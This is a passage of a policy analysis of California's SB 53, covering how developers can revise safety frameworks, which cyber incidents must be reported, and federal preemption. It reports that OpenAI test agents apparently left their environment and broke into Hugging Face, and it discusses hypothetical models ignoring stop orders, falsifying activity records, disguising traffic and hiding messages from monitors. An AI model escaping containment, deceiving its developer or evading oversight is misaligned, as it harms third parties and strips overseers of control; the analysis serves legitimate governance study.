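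Vague wording in a company's framework may protect it more than the statutory definition does. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its framework does not assign particular safeguards to particular cyber tiers. xAI applies safeguards "as appropriate". An outsider would struggle to prove that either company had broken such a commitment, regardless of who directed the attack.

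The state also has to find out about a breach, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls what the law provides merely "disclosure of intent". That understates the duty to comply, which turns stated intentions about catastrophic risk into legal obligations. But the criticism is right about verification, because the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its tests.

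The maximum penalty for each proven violation is only 0.2 percent of the revenue a company must exceed to count as a large developer.

### How a company can withdraw a commitment

A developer can usually avoid a penalty for breaking a commitment in its framework by changing the framework first. SB 53 requires the developer to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The act sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require the state's approval. A company could give as its justification that competitors do not test for human-directed attacks, and the Attorney General would have no obvious ground to object.

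SB 53 requires OpenAI's framework to describe how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk of an autonomous cyberattack that does enough harm to count as catastrophic. The framework would no longer meet the act's requirements if OpenAI deleted the whole cyber section, but it might still comply if OpenAI deleted only the parts about helping human attackers.

The 30 days also allow a delay between a change and its publication. A developer could withdraw a cyber test on 1 March, release a model without running it on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The public might learn of the change earlier from the report that must accompany the release, which has to summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. But if the framework no longer includes a test for human-directed attacks, the report doesn't have to summarize that test.

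xAI's two versions show how much a framework can change in six months. In December the company set a numerical limit on how often a model could answer restricted biology and chemistry questions (fewer than one in 20), and another on how often it could give dishonest answers in a particular test (fewer than one in two). Neither number is in the June document. On cyberattacks, both versions promise tests of the models' hacking skills and of their resistance to users who try to get around safeguards, but only the December version names the hacking benchmarks. In June xAI also acknowledged that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help.

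Dropping numerical limits looks like a material change, and replacing "critical infrastructure" with a broader phrase may be one too. The June document does not list or justify these changes, though xAI could publish its justification separately. OpenAI has committed to recording material changes and its reasons for them in a changelog.

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would keep companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". That is a reasonable claim about catastrophic risks, but the law does not stop a company from openly abandoning an extra commitment. Outsiders have also begun to watch for changes. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, classed a September change to OpenAI's framework web page as formatting. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks.

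### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the accusation, saying a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's Preparedness Framework. The state department Fortune asked would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

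The dispute shows how a developer can defend itself by interpreting its own framework. SB 53 does not specify whose interpretation prevails when a framework is ambiguous. A court could interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or defer to the company's explanation if it is reasonable. Because the maximum penalty is small, a company might pay it rather than let a court decide.

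OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework. This makes it harder to base a claim on a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, because the duty to comply applies to the document the company publishes under the act. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, but it reserves the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

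### Which cyber events must developers report?

Developers have to report critical safety incidents to OES. The minimum harm differs a great deal between the four categories.

| Category | A cyber example | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Hackers steal a model and use it to disable a hospital | One death or bodily injury |
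| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A model acting alone wipes computers at hundreds of companies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | A model ignores an order to stop and shuts down an ambulance service | One death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | A model falsifies its activity records to hide an attack | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

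These rules treat human-directed attacks inconsistently. If criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to attack a hospital, one injured patient may be enough to make the theft reportable. The developer usually has nothing to report if they use an ordinary paid account instead, even if they kill 200 patients, because no one stole the weights and the attack was not autonomous. OpenAI may investigate such an attack under its incident plan, which it describes as broader than the law, but it reports to the authorities only what they require or what it considers advisable.

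Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, such as a report from a hospital that discovers a model's part in an attack.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

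The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was not reportable under SB 53, even though it was close to the autonomous cyberattack the law describes. It was close because, according to OpenAI, nobody directed its model to get onto the internet.

Harm from a catastrophic risk must meet the statutory minimum, and a break-in at one software company is very unlikely to injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of harm on that scale, so "materialization" more naturally means that such harm occurred. The Attorney General could argue instead that the risk "materialized" once the autonomous attack happened, so that any resulting harm counted.

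OpenAI evidently lost some control of its agents, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to unauthorized access to model weights, so if the agents had copied another company's frontier model from Hugging Face's servers, that would not have been reportable either unless someone was hurt.

The deception category is harder to rule out because it requires no minimum level of harm. An agent that leaves a test environment and hacks another company may well demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer, so testing alone would not trigger the exclusion.

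The Attorney General would still have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. Disguising forbidden traffic as permitted traffic or hiding messages from OpenAI's monitors would be deceptive, but finding an unguarded route to the internet is not obviously so. Pho's report that SB 53 did not cover the attack is right about the three categories that require harm, but whether the deception category covers it depends on what the agents did to avoid detection.

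The public has no easy way to learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Snow's August remark about voluntary disclosure does not show what OES received in confidence. OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies.

OES might also have learned of the danger from OpenAI's regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 requires frameworks to address the risk that a model used internally will get around its developer's oversight, and OpenAI's framework covers some internal deployments for this reason. The act does not define "internal use", but testing agents inside the company fits the ordinary meaning. If that counts as internal use, the Attorney General could examine whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures, even if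 OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

### Could federal law replace SB 53?

By June 2026 the federal government's stated goal was a national framework that could override state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The study found that the strictest state proposals had failed to gain support, while modest ones that reflected industry practice had become law. SB 53 fits this pattern, as Anthropic has said that much of its compliance framework developed from practices it had followed for years.

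In a policy paper published that month, Anthropic opposed federal preemption (the replacement of state law by federal law) unless Congress enacted a system at least as strong as the paper's proposals. Even then, the company wanted Congress to displace state rules only on the subjects that federal law covered, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

SB 53 already lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if its standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it would violate SB 53. The federal standard would not have to require a report to California, so OES could lose some of the information it now receives. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

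Full preemption would end California's power to enforce companies' frameworks under SB 53. Companies could still keep their promises about human-directed attacks, and European rules might still require some of those promises. A federal law could close the gap in SB 53's definition if it covered serious help for attackers, but not if it copied that definition.

### The reviews due in 2027

The California Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover. It must consider international and federal thresholds and the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and governments. It must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let companies determine before training or release whether the law applies to them.

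For instance, the department might recommend a lower computing threshold if smaller models became much better at hacking. A lower threshold would require more developers to assess autonomous cyberattacks, but the act would still leave out human-directed attacks because the department's review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The Legislature can change that definition at any time, but SB 53 does not require any agency to recommend changes to it.

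From January 2027, OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. OES must anonymize and combine the information, so readers may not be able to tell whether it includes the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures.

Neither report is likely to show how many serious attacks the law misses. If criminals closely supervise a model while using it to shut down a water system, the developer usually has no duty to report the attack, so it may not appear in OES's figures. A low number of incidents in 2027 could mean that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure are rare, or only that people direct most of them.
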